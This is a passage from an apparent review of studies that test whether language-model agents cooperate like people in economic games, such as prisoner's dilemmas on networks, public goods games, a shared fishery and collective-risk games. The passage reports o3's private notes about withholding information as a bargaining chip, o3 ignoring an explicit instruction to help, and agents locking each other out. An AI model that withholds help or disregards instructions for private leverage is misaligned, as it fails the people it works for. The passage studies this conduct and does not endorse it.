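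A simple program that always asked, always sent and submitted immediately completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, Claude Sonnet 4 65%, OpenAI's o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%. General ability had almost no correlation with performance across the eight models tested, but eight is too few to rule one out.

Low output can also come from a lack of skill, so Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% of the maximum when a program answered every request, so it could do the work, but it reached only 15% when a program made the requests and o3 had to answer them. GPT-4.1 Mini did badly in both conditions, which suggests a lack of skill. In Affonso's games, which ask for one simple choice per round, GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated at about the human one-shot rate.

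The agents' private notes support this diagnosis for o3. About 39% of its notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, as in "Q50 (value 100) will be a great bargaining chip", compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4. Yadav and colleagues also class o3-mini as uncooperative, because it reached only 17% with automated requests, but the evidence is weaker. It had answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version, and its notes hardly ever mentioned withholding, so it may just have handled the large number of requests badly.

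A bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information sent, a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. The model had largely ignored an explicit instruction to help but responded strongly to this small private reward. A researcher who used it to simulate colleagues in a firm could easily conclude that people share information only when someone pays them. Real colleagues also hoard information, and the experiment had no human participants, so the results can't show how large that error would be.

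### Two types of agent in a society of 225

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, looked for similar differences in a larger population. They placed 225 agents in nine city blocks that could each hold 50 and let them move. An agent's satisfaction peaks at 1.0 when its block is half full, and it drops less when the block is slightly crowded (0.9 at 60% full) than when it is slightly empty (0.8 at 40% full).

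This creates a dilemma, because a move that benefits one agent can lower total satisfaction. Suppose an agent moves from a block of 20 residents to one with 29. Its own satisfaction rises from 0.8 to 0.9, but its 19 former neighbours lose 0.04 each and its 29 new ones lose 0.02 each, so total satisfaction falls by 1.24. The total is highest when every block has 25 residents.

Li and colleagues found two types of model, which they call "Altruistic Optimizers" and "Adaptive Egoists". Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models, which are Altruistic Optimizers, always reached the best possible distribution. About half of the moves by Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 raised the total without benefiting the agent that moved. Among the Adaptive Egoists, o1-mini and o3-mini settled at about 86% of the maximum and Qwen2.5-7B at 93%. More than half of o3-mini's moves lowered the total without making the agent that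 moved worse off. A public message board raised o1-mini's result to 93% but made almost no difference to o3-mini's.

Li and colleagues recommend the models they class as egoists for simulating human societies, and argue that choosing a model means choosing a theory of human behaviour. The argument is sound, but the recommendation lacks support because they ran no sessions with people, which they list as future work. Their labels may also fail to separate selfishness from poor calculation. They class Qwen2.5-7B as an egoist, yet without the message board none of its moves counted as egoistic, and a third left both the agent and the group worse off.

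### Tests from the second half of 2026

Later studies confirm that models differ, but they also show that cooperation by the same developer's models varies between experiments. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical agents decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Claude cooperated 100% of the time, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen 0%. Yet the small Qwen model in Gao and Raffo's experiment always cooperated, and a newer Qwen model in Affonso's did so 49% of the time. Claude stopped cooperating altogether in a public goods game in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), where agents learned how similar the other players were to them.

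Two studies found more agreement among models. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 behaved more alike than older models that did not reason at length before answering. All three cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation, with an average cooperation rate of 62%, compared with 42% for partners with a bad reputation. *Not a Monolith* (2026) had models from four Chinese companies write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then simulated evolution in which successful strategies spread. Cooperative strategies prevailed for these models under balanced conditions without random errors, as they had for Western models, but behaviour otherwise varied by company.

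Models that cooperate in games may not cooperate in other settings. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a model had to translate the same program into three different programming languages, and none knew at first that the others existed. Of 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the two most cooperative models in Affonso's ranking, ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement.

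"Too cooperative" therefore describes one version of a model in one kind of situation. A forecaster who picks a model for its price or reasoning ability also picks a cooperation rate, usually without knowing it, and that choice can determine whether the forecast overestimates or underestimates coordination. The only way to find out which is to test that exact version in the game being simulated and compare it with people who played the same game. The result no longer applies once the developer replaces the model. If a simulation switched from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4, cooperation could double even though nothing in the simulated world had changed.

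## A prisoner's dilemma on networks of more than 600 players

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) replaced 1,229 students who had played a prisoner's dilemma in 2011 with LLM agents, keeping the same payoffs, networks and number of rounds. In most conditions, the agents cooperated slightly less on average than the students. Individual agents resembled individual students much less than the averages suggest.

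### What the students did

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer et al., 2012) reports an experiment with 17- and 18-year-olds from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. Each student played only with their neighbours in one of two networks. The first was a lattice of 625 students with four neighbours each. The second was a heterogeneous network of 604 students, who had between 2 and 16 neighbours each.

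In each round, students chose to cooperate or defect by picking one of two colours, and the choice applied to all their neighbours. For each neighbour who cooperated, a student earned 7 units by cooperating or 10 by defecting. A student earned nothing from neighbours who defected. So if two of four neighbours cooperated, cooperating earned 14 units and defecting 20.

Cooperation among the students started at around 60%, dropped quickly to 40% and then drifted down to about 30%, with nearly identical curves on the two networks. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted this from simulations that used the decision rules people had followed in earlier experiments. Many theorists had expected the uneven network to help cooperation, because in their models players copy whichever neighbour earns most, and cooperators survive by forming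 clusters. The students responded to how their neighbours had acted, but showed no sign of responding to what those neighbours had earned.

After 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, the same students played 59 more in which the computer gave them new neighbours every round. Cooperation was lower in this part, but some of the difference may come from experience, since this part always came second. Another weakness of the data is that the computer made about a tenth of all moves. It moved for any student who took longer than 20 seconds, usually repeating the student's last choice.

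### Choosing one model out of nine

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first ran nine models with downloadable weights on the lattice: five versions of Llama, two of DeepSeek, one SmolLM and one Qwen. Their cooperation rates differed widely. Llama 4 came closest to the students overall, so the researchers used it for nearly everything that followed.

Llama 4's closeness to the human average on the lattice is not evidence that language models cooperate like people, because one of nine very different models is likely to land near that average by luck. The researchers did not use the variety among agents, their reactions to neighbours, the uneven network or the changing neighbours to select the model, so these remain real tests. Failures on them are stronger evidence than successes, because the researchers had picked the model for its resemblance to people.

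In the screening, Qwen3 32B cooperated the most of the nine models and ranked second in closeness to the students. If that ranking is based on average cooperation, the seven models ranked below it must all have cooperated less than the students did.

The prompt may partly explain the shortfall. It told the agents that their goal was to "maximize your own ECUs", the experiment's currency, while the students' instructions set no goal. It also told the agents that their neighbours were human, which substantially changed the agents' behaviour, according to Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues. The shortfall is therefore a finding about Llama 4 with this prompt, and a different wording might have removed or reversed it.

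### Similar averages, much less variety

The table gives the average cooperation rate in each condition. The standard deviation, in percentage points, measures how much individual rates differed.

| Condition | Students: average | Students: standard deviation | Agents: average | Agents: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
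| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

The agents' average cooperation was 5 to 9 points below the students' in three conditions and 4 points above it in the fourth. With fixed neighbours, the agents' cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as the students' did. Judged by these curves alone, the agents might seem accurate enough for forecasting.

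The spread in cooperation rates is much further off. Some spread is due to luck, since even identical players who choose at random won't all cooperate equally often. If every agent on the fixed lattice had had a 29.1% chance of cooperating in each of the 51 rounds, the standard deviation of their cooperation rates would have been √(0.291 × 0.709 / 51), or 6.4 points. The actual figure was 6.9, so the 625 agents differed from one another barely more than identical players choosing at random would. For the students, luck alone would have produced 6.8 points, but the actual figure was 17.0. Some of them almost never cooperated and a few nearly always did.

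On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, the spread in the agents' cooperation nearly matched the students', but this may be a coincidence. The agents varied little on the lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, so their variation on the uneven network probably came from their different positions. The students varied about equally on both networks, and their cooperation showed no significant trend with the number of neighbours, so their variation came from differences between the students themselves.

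Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the whole distributions, using the Wasserstein distance. On the fixed lattice, the agents were 10.1 points from the students, while simulated coin-flippers with the students' exact average were 8.5 points away. The coin-flippers were closer to the students than the agents were in three of the four conditions, partly because the agents' average was wrong. The students' standard deviation on the lattice was two and a half times what independent choices around a common average would produce, which makes it hard to accept the researchers' interpretation of the lattice result, that such choices can largely explain the students' variety there.

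Two simple remedies did little to restore the missing variety. The first was telling the agents that they were high-school students, giving them a gender, or both. The second was assigning each agent a random temperature between 0 and 2.

### Reactions to the neighbours

The students' choices depended on their own last move as well as their neighbours'. On the lattice, students who had just cooperated cooperated again about 46% of the time if none of their neighbours had cooperated and 58% if all had. Students who had just defected cooperated 35% of the time if no neighbour had and 20% if all had. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. The percentages come from straight lines fitted to the data. They also explain why the network hardly mattered. If everyone's neighbours cooperate at the average rate, students following this pattern settle at 37% cooperation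 on a network of any shape, and the students on the lattice averaged 36.8%.

The agents followed different rules from the students. On the fixed lattice, the typical gap between the agents' and students' probabilities of cooperating was 40 percentage points after a cooperative move and 24 after a defection. These figures are root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large gaps. The agents often responded more strongly to their neighbours than the students did, and their probabilities of cooperating didn't consistently follow straight lines. After a defection on the lattice, their response to neighbours ran in the opposite direction to the students'.

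The moodiness was also missing. On the fixed lattice, students repeated their last move 64% of the time and agents 58%. Combined with the average cooperation rates, these figures give a rough estimate of how often each group cooperated after each kind of move:

| | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 51% | 28% |
| Agents | 28% | 30% |

An agent's own last move thus made almost no difference to its next one. The computer's automatic moves exaggerate the students' consistency, but they can explain only about a third of the 23-point gap. Part of the rest probably reflects lasting differences between students, since someone who has just cooperated is more likely to be a habitual cooperator. If so, the agents' lack of moodiness and their lack of variety are partly the same error.

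Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that matching the overall trend may be enough to forecast a total under conditions close to the original experiment, but not to forecast the effect of a new incentive or policy.

### Adding random players

Some students appeared to have played without a stable strategy, or even at random. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues therefore replaced some of the agents with players that cooperated or defected with equal probability. On the lattice, they tried replacing from 10% to 90% of the agents and chose 20% as their main example.

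| Share of random players | Error in cooperation rate per round | Distance between distributions | Error in reactions after cooperating | Error in reactions after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8 | 10.1 | 39.7 | 23.7 |
| 20% | 10.9 | 8.1 | 25.5 | 18.0 |
| 50% | 5.7 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 14.0 |
| 60% | 4.9 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 13.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 18.1 |

With 20% random players, the variety among individuals and their reactions to neighbours became more human, but large errors remained. The cooperation rate in each round moved slightly further from the students'. The random players cooperated half the time, which should have raised the low average, so the remaining agents probably responded by cooperating less. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, the distance between the distributions grew from 9.1 to 9.5 percentage points.

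The main reason for choosing 20% was that the round-to-round fluctuations then most closely matched the students', with a correlation of 0.47 instead of 0.28. This is weak support, because random players have no obvious way of reproducing the timing of the students' fluctuations, and the best of ten settings, each apparently run once, may have scored highest by chance.

By the other measures, the simulation came closest to the students when about half the players or more were flipping coins. The match for reactions after cooperating kept improving until 90% of players were random, because students who had just cooperated did so again about half the time, the same rate a coin flip gives. A better score therefore doesn't mean that the model has learned anything about people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues warn against treating the random players as a correction that makes the model human-like.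 Other ways to restore variety also need testing against both individual reactions and averages.

### Fixed and changing partners

People usually cooperate more when they keep the same partners, because they can reward cooperation and punish defection. On both networks, the students cooperated about 8 points less with changing neighbours than with fixed ones. The agents cooperated 5 points less on the lattice but 5 points more on the uneven network. With changing neighbours, the agents cooperated 12 points more on the uneven network than on the lattice, compared with 3 points for the students. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues say the model reproduces the finding that the shape of the network doesn't matter, but it does so only with fixed neighbours.

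Network shape also mattered in *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025), which gave copies of a small Llama model different personality types and placed 50 of them on various networks. Average cooperation was 67.5% when the best-connected tenth had a sociable, cooperative personality and 28.0% when they had a commanding, goal-oriented one. Unlike the students, the agents could treat each neighbour differently, and Qiu had no human data for comparison. A platform designer who relied on this simulation might try to win over the best-connected users, but the experiment in Aragón gives no sign that such people have that much influence.

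Qiu also found more cooperation on a regular network than on networks with random shortcuts, and attributes this to tightly knit neighbourhoods that protect cooperators. But the regular network was the least tightly knit of the four networks in Qiu's figures.

In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to repeat an experiment by Rand and colleagues (2014), in which people sat in a ring and could pay 10 points per neighbour to give each neighbour a larger benefit. People sustained cooperation when the ratio of benefit to cost exceeded the number of neighbours. With two neighbours and a benefit of 60 points, people cooperated more on a fixed ring than when the computer kept mixing the players, while GPT-4 cooperated more when the players were mixed. GPT-3.5 stayed near 50% cooperation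 in the larger rings whatever the benefit or the number of neighbours. On fixed rings, both models tended to alternate between higher and lower cooperation from one round to the next.

Han and colleagues conclude that language models don't distinguish between fixed and mixed populations. That is too strong for GPT-4, which cooperated at high rates on sparse rings with large benefits and much less on dense ones. It responded to the incentives, but stable partners did not help it cooperate the way they help people. The evidence comes from only two old models, with five runs per setting, and the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma.

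Gao and Raffo found a larger gap in a small study of small models. When partners changed, people's cooperation roughly halved, from 56.1% to 28.5%, while Falcon, Gemma and Qwen stayed above 80%. Of the five models, Gemma's cooperation fell the most, from 93% to 88%, while Llama and Phi cooperated more. Each model played only one run of 100 rounds per condition. With changing partners, its opponent was an agent without memory, which may have been much more cooperative than the strangers people faced. Qwen scored 300 points, which means that both it and its opponent cooperated in every round. The models' high cooperation rates may therefore partly reflect cooperative opponents.

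The human data come from *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022), in which 92 people played with a fixed partner and 96 with changing partners. Those with a fixed partner fell into three groups of similar size: 30 experienced mostly mutual cooperation, 30 mostly mutual defection and 32 a mixture. People with changing partners couldn't settle into such patterns, and only 52% of them said the other player's last move had influenced them, compared with 80% of those with a fixed partner. The average cooperation rate of 56.1% therefore describes few of the pairs. A simulation in which every pair cooperated 56% of the time would match that average but miss the pairs that mostly cooperated and those that mostly defected.

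## Paying into a shared pool: public goods and collective risk

Average contributions can also hide a trend across rounds. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a ten-round public goods game in St. Gallen in which people could give up to 20 tokens per round. Their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens each round, or about eight tokens from the first round to the last. Teo ran the same game with agents built on Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and the agents' average contribution rose slightly over the ten rounds at every model size.

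### Contributions that don't decline

The experiment tested all 360 combinations of six model sizes (0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts), five temperatures, two levels of numerical precision, base and instruction-tuned versions, and neutral, cooperative or competitive wording. In each combination, 96 agents played in 24 groups to match the human sample.

Contributions rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, depending on model size. They fell in only a few settings, all of which used the 3-billion-parameter model with competitive wording, and the steepest fall was 0.63 tokens per round. No setting reproduced the human distribution of choices either. The average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was between 0.40 and 0.52 for every model size, where 0 would be a perfect match.

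The settings did change other aspects of play:

| Change | First-round contribution | Contribution in rounds 6 to 10 | Upward drift | Spread in round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | no clear change | slightly lower | smaller | wider |
| Higher temperature | slightly higher | slightly lower | smaller | wider |
| Instruction tuning | higher (the largest effect) | higher | smaller | no clear change |
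| Higher precision | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

Teo also asked agents how much they would give if the others gave a certain average amount. For every extra token from the others, the largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for human conditional cooperators. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave only 0.12 to 0.23 more. So the largest model responded to hypothetical contributions much as many people do, but its own contributions didn't decline in the actual game.

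Teo concludes that the models retrieve a fixed response to a type of game rather than revising their beliefs from round to round. The flat contributions are weak evidence for this because all the agents in a setting were identical, and identical conditional cooperators can keep their contributions level even if they revise their beliefs after each round.

The last round is a better test, because a player who plans ahead has a reason to defect in it whatever the others are like. Even when the prompt pointed out the final round, the largest model kept contributing its usual amount at every temperature but one. It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the end of the game was uncertain than when the number of rounds was fixed, so its contributions varied with the type of game even though they generally didn't drop in the last round. Several of the larger models in Affonso's comparison did defect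 in the last round, and Teo suggests that planning backward from the end may appear only in models more capable than these.

Pooling agents with different settings raised the relative spread of choices from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200. But a wider spread doesn't by itself mean that the simulation now includes the missing free riders.

### Models that reason before they choose

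Free riding is common among models trained to reason at length before answering. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared pairs of models from four developers in a one-shot game where four players each give all or none of their points, and every point given returns half a point to each player. Each model made the choice 100 times.

| Developer | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
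|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96% contributed | o1: 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23% | R1: 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99% | the same model with extended thinking: 93% |

People contribute about 38% of what they hold in public goods games. OpenAI's and Google's models contributed far more than that without reasoning and far less with it. But GPT-4o and o1 were trained separately and may differ in more than their reasoning. Anthropic's is the cleanest comparison because the same model ran with extended thinking on and off, and its contributions differed by only six percentage points.

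Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o itself reason in steps, and its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps, and in one example the last was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", so part of the fall may come from a selfish goal that the steps added to the prompt. Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its first decision lowered cooperation by 58%, though a request to reconsider may also suggest that the first answer was wrong.

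In a ten-round version, groups of four GPT-4o agents almost always contributed and earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents contributed about 20% of the time and earned 740. In groups with two of each, the contribution rate started at 57.5% and ended below 50%. GPT-4o gave less over time and o1 gave somewhat more. A simulation built on either model alone would not show this interaction, which resembles the one behind the decline in human contributions.

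Some reasoning models free-ride even when others can punish them. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues (2006) in which players choose between two groups every round. In one group, members can spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. The other group allows no rewards or punishments. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds, and each received 20 tokens per round. A group's total contributions grew by 60% before its members shared them equally.

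| | Average contribution | Decisions to give 5 tokens or fewer | Choices of the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% in the final rounds | 93% in the final rounds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
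| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

All the models except Llama contributed less than people did, including the chat models that seem generous in one-shot games. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, contributed in only 23% of Li and Shirado's one-shot games but gave 72% of its tokens in this repeated game, where members could reward one another.

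Among the reasoning models, o1-mini's contributions collapsed over time, while o3-mini on its low and medium settings gave about 10 tokens whatever happened. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini only once each, so their results for those two are rough.

People and models also enforced cooperation differently. People handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o hardly ever punished. A researcher who used chat models to test a system of fines might see contributions stay high and credit the fines, even though the agents had barely used them.

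### Emptying a shared lake

A selfish agent that calculates its own payoff will free-ride in a public goods game, but the same agent can show restraint when a group shares a resource that regrows, because it loses future income if the resource collapses. This may be why more capable models did better in GovSim, the simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024).

In its best-known version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. They choose their catches in private, learn what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double each month, up to 100 tons. If the lake starts full, the group can therefore take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock never recovers. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

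Most of the societies collapsed, and only about 25 of the 195 runs across the 13 models in the main results sustained the resource for the full 12 months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus (47%) and GPT-4 Turbo (40%). Eight models failed in every run, and four of those used up the resource in the first month each time.

Piatti and colleagues attribute the collapses mainly to the agents' failure to work out the long-term effects of each catch. In support of this, the agents preserved the resource significantly longer when the prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone did the same. Talking to each other also reduced overuse by 21%. But cooperation was fragile, and survival fell from 53% to 33% when a newcomer who cared only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months.

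These collapses are poor evidence of selfishness, since an agent can also empty the lake by misjudging how fast fish reproduce. They also don't show that agents are worse than people at managing a commons, because no people took part. *Draining the Energy Commons*, a 2026 study of a shared energy supply, helps separate the explanations by calculating whether a central planner could have sustained the resource, which at least shows whether a collapse was avoidable.

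Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated key GovSim experiments and confirmed that large models can sustain the resource with or without the extra moral prompt, while smaller ones fail without it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a later extension that let agents write their own rules, fine one another and expel members. It reports that when fish were abundant, this raised by 22.5 percentage points the share of runs in which all five agents survived, but the advantage disappeared when the lake could no longer feed all five.

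### When paying is worth it

A collective-risk game adds a target and a risk of loss to the shared pool. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses the rules of a climate-change experiment by Milinski and colleagues (2008). Six players start with 40 units each and make nonrefundable payments of 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a single lottery applies to the whole group, and with probability *p* everyone loses what they have left.

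Whether the group should pay depends on *p*. Suppose the players pay a total of X.

- If X is at least 120, the group keeps 240 − X. This is largest when X is exactly 120, which leaves 120 units, or 20 per player.
- If X is below 120, the group keeps (1 − p)(240 − X) on average. This is largest when nobody pays anything, which leaves 40(1 − p) per player.

Paying is therefore better for the group when 20 > 40(1 − p), or p > 1/2. At a risk of 10%, players who pay nothing expect to keep 36 units each, which is 16 more than if they all paid the fair share of 20. At 90%, they expect to keep only 4, which is 16 less than if they all paid it. At any risk below 100%, players who pay something but miss the target are worse off on average than if they had paid nothing.

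A player's best choice also depends on what the others pay. Above p = 1/2, a player whose five partners each pay 20 does best to pay 20 as well, since the group would fail without that contribution. If the partners pay nothing, the player does best to pay nothing too, because one person's 40 units cannot reach the target. At high risk, a selfish player may well cooperate if they expect the others to. These calculations assume that players care only about their average earnings, not about uncertainty.

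### The same payment at every risk

In the experiment by Milinski and colleagues, no group reached the target when the risk was 10%, and half did when it was 90%. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) note that most groups fell just short, so they paid heavily and got no protection.

Huynh and colleagues tested five models that a company might deploy in large numbers. Each game had six copies of the same model, with ten games at each of 11 risk levels.

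| | Paid per player at 0% risk | 10% | 50% | 90% | Groups reaching the target at 10% risk | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 0% | 0% |
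| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 100% | 100% |

Four of the models contributed close to the fair share at every risk above zero. Grok contributed far more, but its contributions did not rise steadily with the risk. Its groups typically reached the target by round seven, and each player then contributed another 13 units with no further benefit.

Claude, Gemini, Luna and Grok cooperated more than people did at both 10% and 90% risk. Qwen matched the human success rate at 10% risk but was 50 percentage points below it at 90%. None of the five reproduced the human response to risk. A government that used these agents to study climate negotiations could conclude that warning people of a greater danger makes no difference, whereas in the human experiment no group succeeded at 10% risk and some did at 90%.

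The human players may have had an extra reason to pay. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90% version, the 120 euros a successful group collected went towards a newspaper advertisement about climate change. The agents' prompt mentioned a "climate account" but no use for the money.

At zero risk, players keep their money whether or not they reach the target, yet every model except Luna paid about as much as usual. Neither caution nor concern for the group can explain these payments, because they help nobody. Caution could explain why a model pays at low risk, since someone who strongly dislikes uncertainty might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40.

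The models did react to their partners. Huynh and colleagues placed one agent with five simple programs that always paid 0, always paid 2 or always paid 4. For every model except Grok, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments, while risk explained at most 5%, including its interaction with partner type. For a player who always made the most profitable choice, risk would have explained half of the variation.

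Their reactions were often wasteful, though. With partners who never pay, the target is out of reach and the best choice is to pay nothing, but every model paid something in every game. Claude, Gemini and Luna stopped once the history showed that the group could no longer succeed, while Qwen and Grok went on to pay another 11 to 12 units each.

### Telling the agents to be selfish

The usual prompt never stated a player's goal. It also said the group "must" reach the target, called the loss a "disaster" and contained two hints at an equal split. Any of these features could have caused the payments, so Huynh and colleagues changed one part of the prompt at a time.

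Removing the hints didn't reduce any model's average payment. Qwen's rose from about 18 to 35 units, which took its groups from never reaching the target to always reaching it, and halved what they earned. Neutral wording changed little at zero risk. The large change came from adding a paragraph which told agents that only their own final cash payoff mattered:

| | 0% risk, neutral wording | 0% risk, selfish goal added | 10% risk, selfish goal added | 90% risk, selfish goal added |
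|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With a selfish goal, Claude and Gemini almost stopped paying when there was no risk but still paid the full share at 10% risk. Only Luna moved from a low payment at low risk to the fair share at high risk. Its adjustment was incomplete, since at 10% its players still paid 7.7 units each and gained nothing because every group missed the target. Qwen paid less at every risk level and still never reached the target. At 90% its players could expect to keep about 3 units each, less than if they had all paid nothing.

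A researcher therefore can't turn a cooperative agent into a realistic one just by telling it to be selfish. The instruction removed most of the zero-risk payments in three models and made Luna respond to the level of risk, but Qwen's groups kept missing the target and Grok hardly changed. Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the goal, in groups of identical agents. They also didn't test an instruction to maximise the group's payoff, so the effect may come partly from stating any clear goal.

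The models' answers to questions about the game poorly predicted how they played. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked one agent per game whether paying 2 every round and reaching the target earns more on average than paying nothing and missing it. Claude was always right, Gemini almost always and Luna 84% of the time, and all three switched their answers as the risk changed. Yet the agents that gave these answers paid nearly the same at 10% risk (20.1 units) as at 90% (20.3 units).

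This doesn't prove they knew the best move and ignored it. The question set out the two plans side by side, while the game left each agent to work out the options itself, and a very cautious player could give the same answers and still pay. But it shows the limits of comprehension checks, which researchers often use to validate a simulation, because all five models answered every question about the rules correctly, including the two that kept paying after their payments had become useless.

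### One missed payment

Qwen's failures come almost entirely from the last round. Its agents paid 2 units in nearly every decision of the first nine rounds, but 95% of them paid nothing in the tenth. If every agent had repeated its ninth-round payment, every group would have reached the target. This does not look like deliberate free-riding, because the agents skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when the others' fair shares were enough.

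A single agent with this habit can make a group of otherwise reliable agents miss the target. Suppose five Gemini agents pay 2 units in every round, and one Qwen agent does the same for nine rounds but pays nothing in the tenth. The pool ends at 5 × 20 + 18 = 118, two units short. At a risk of 90%, each Gemini agent then expects to keep 0.1 × 20 = 2 units instead of 20. The Qwen agent expects to keep 0.1 × 22 = 2.2, almost 18 less than if it had made the last payment. The others can't react because they learn of the missed payment only after the game is over.

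In the actual games, groups of six Gemini agents never failed to reach the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 attempts. Groups of five Claude agents and one Qwen agent succeeded all 30 times, because Claude tends to pay slightly more than its share, which builds up a reserve. Gemini pays exactly its share, which is the most efficient strategy among copies of itself but one of the most fragile with other agents. A forecast based on identical agents would miss that fragility.

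### Which model takes over

Users may switch to whichever agent earns the most, so Huynh and colleagues also calculated which model would spread. They used the payoffs from the recorded games and assumed that agents tend to copy the model that earns more. Occasionally a different model enters, and it either takes over the population or dies out.

Within any one group, an agent that pays less keeps more, whether or not the group succeeds. Selection therefore favours Qwen at every risk level when the population is only six agents, who all play together. At 90% risk, this population reaches the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model were chosen at random.

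In a population of 30 that forms new groups at random, Gemini wins instead at risks of 50% and 90%. A lone Qwen agent still earns more than the five agents it plays with, but it usually makes their group miss the target. Each of the 29 Gemini agents meets it in only 5 out of 29 games on average, and keeps its full 20 units in the rest. Gemini therefore earns more across the population, even though it earns less than Qwen in every group they share. Gemini already wins in populations of as few as seven or eight agents. At 10% risk, where reaching the target isn't worth the cost, Qwen wins in both populations.

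Removing one of the five models can change which one wins, and so can changing how strongly earnings influence imitation. When that influence is weak, Luna narrowly leads in the population of six at moderate and high risk. A forecast that competition will drive out or reward cooperative agents may therefore depend less on the agents than on how many the researcher put in the simulation and which ones interacted.

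## Bargaining and group discussion, before and after post-training

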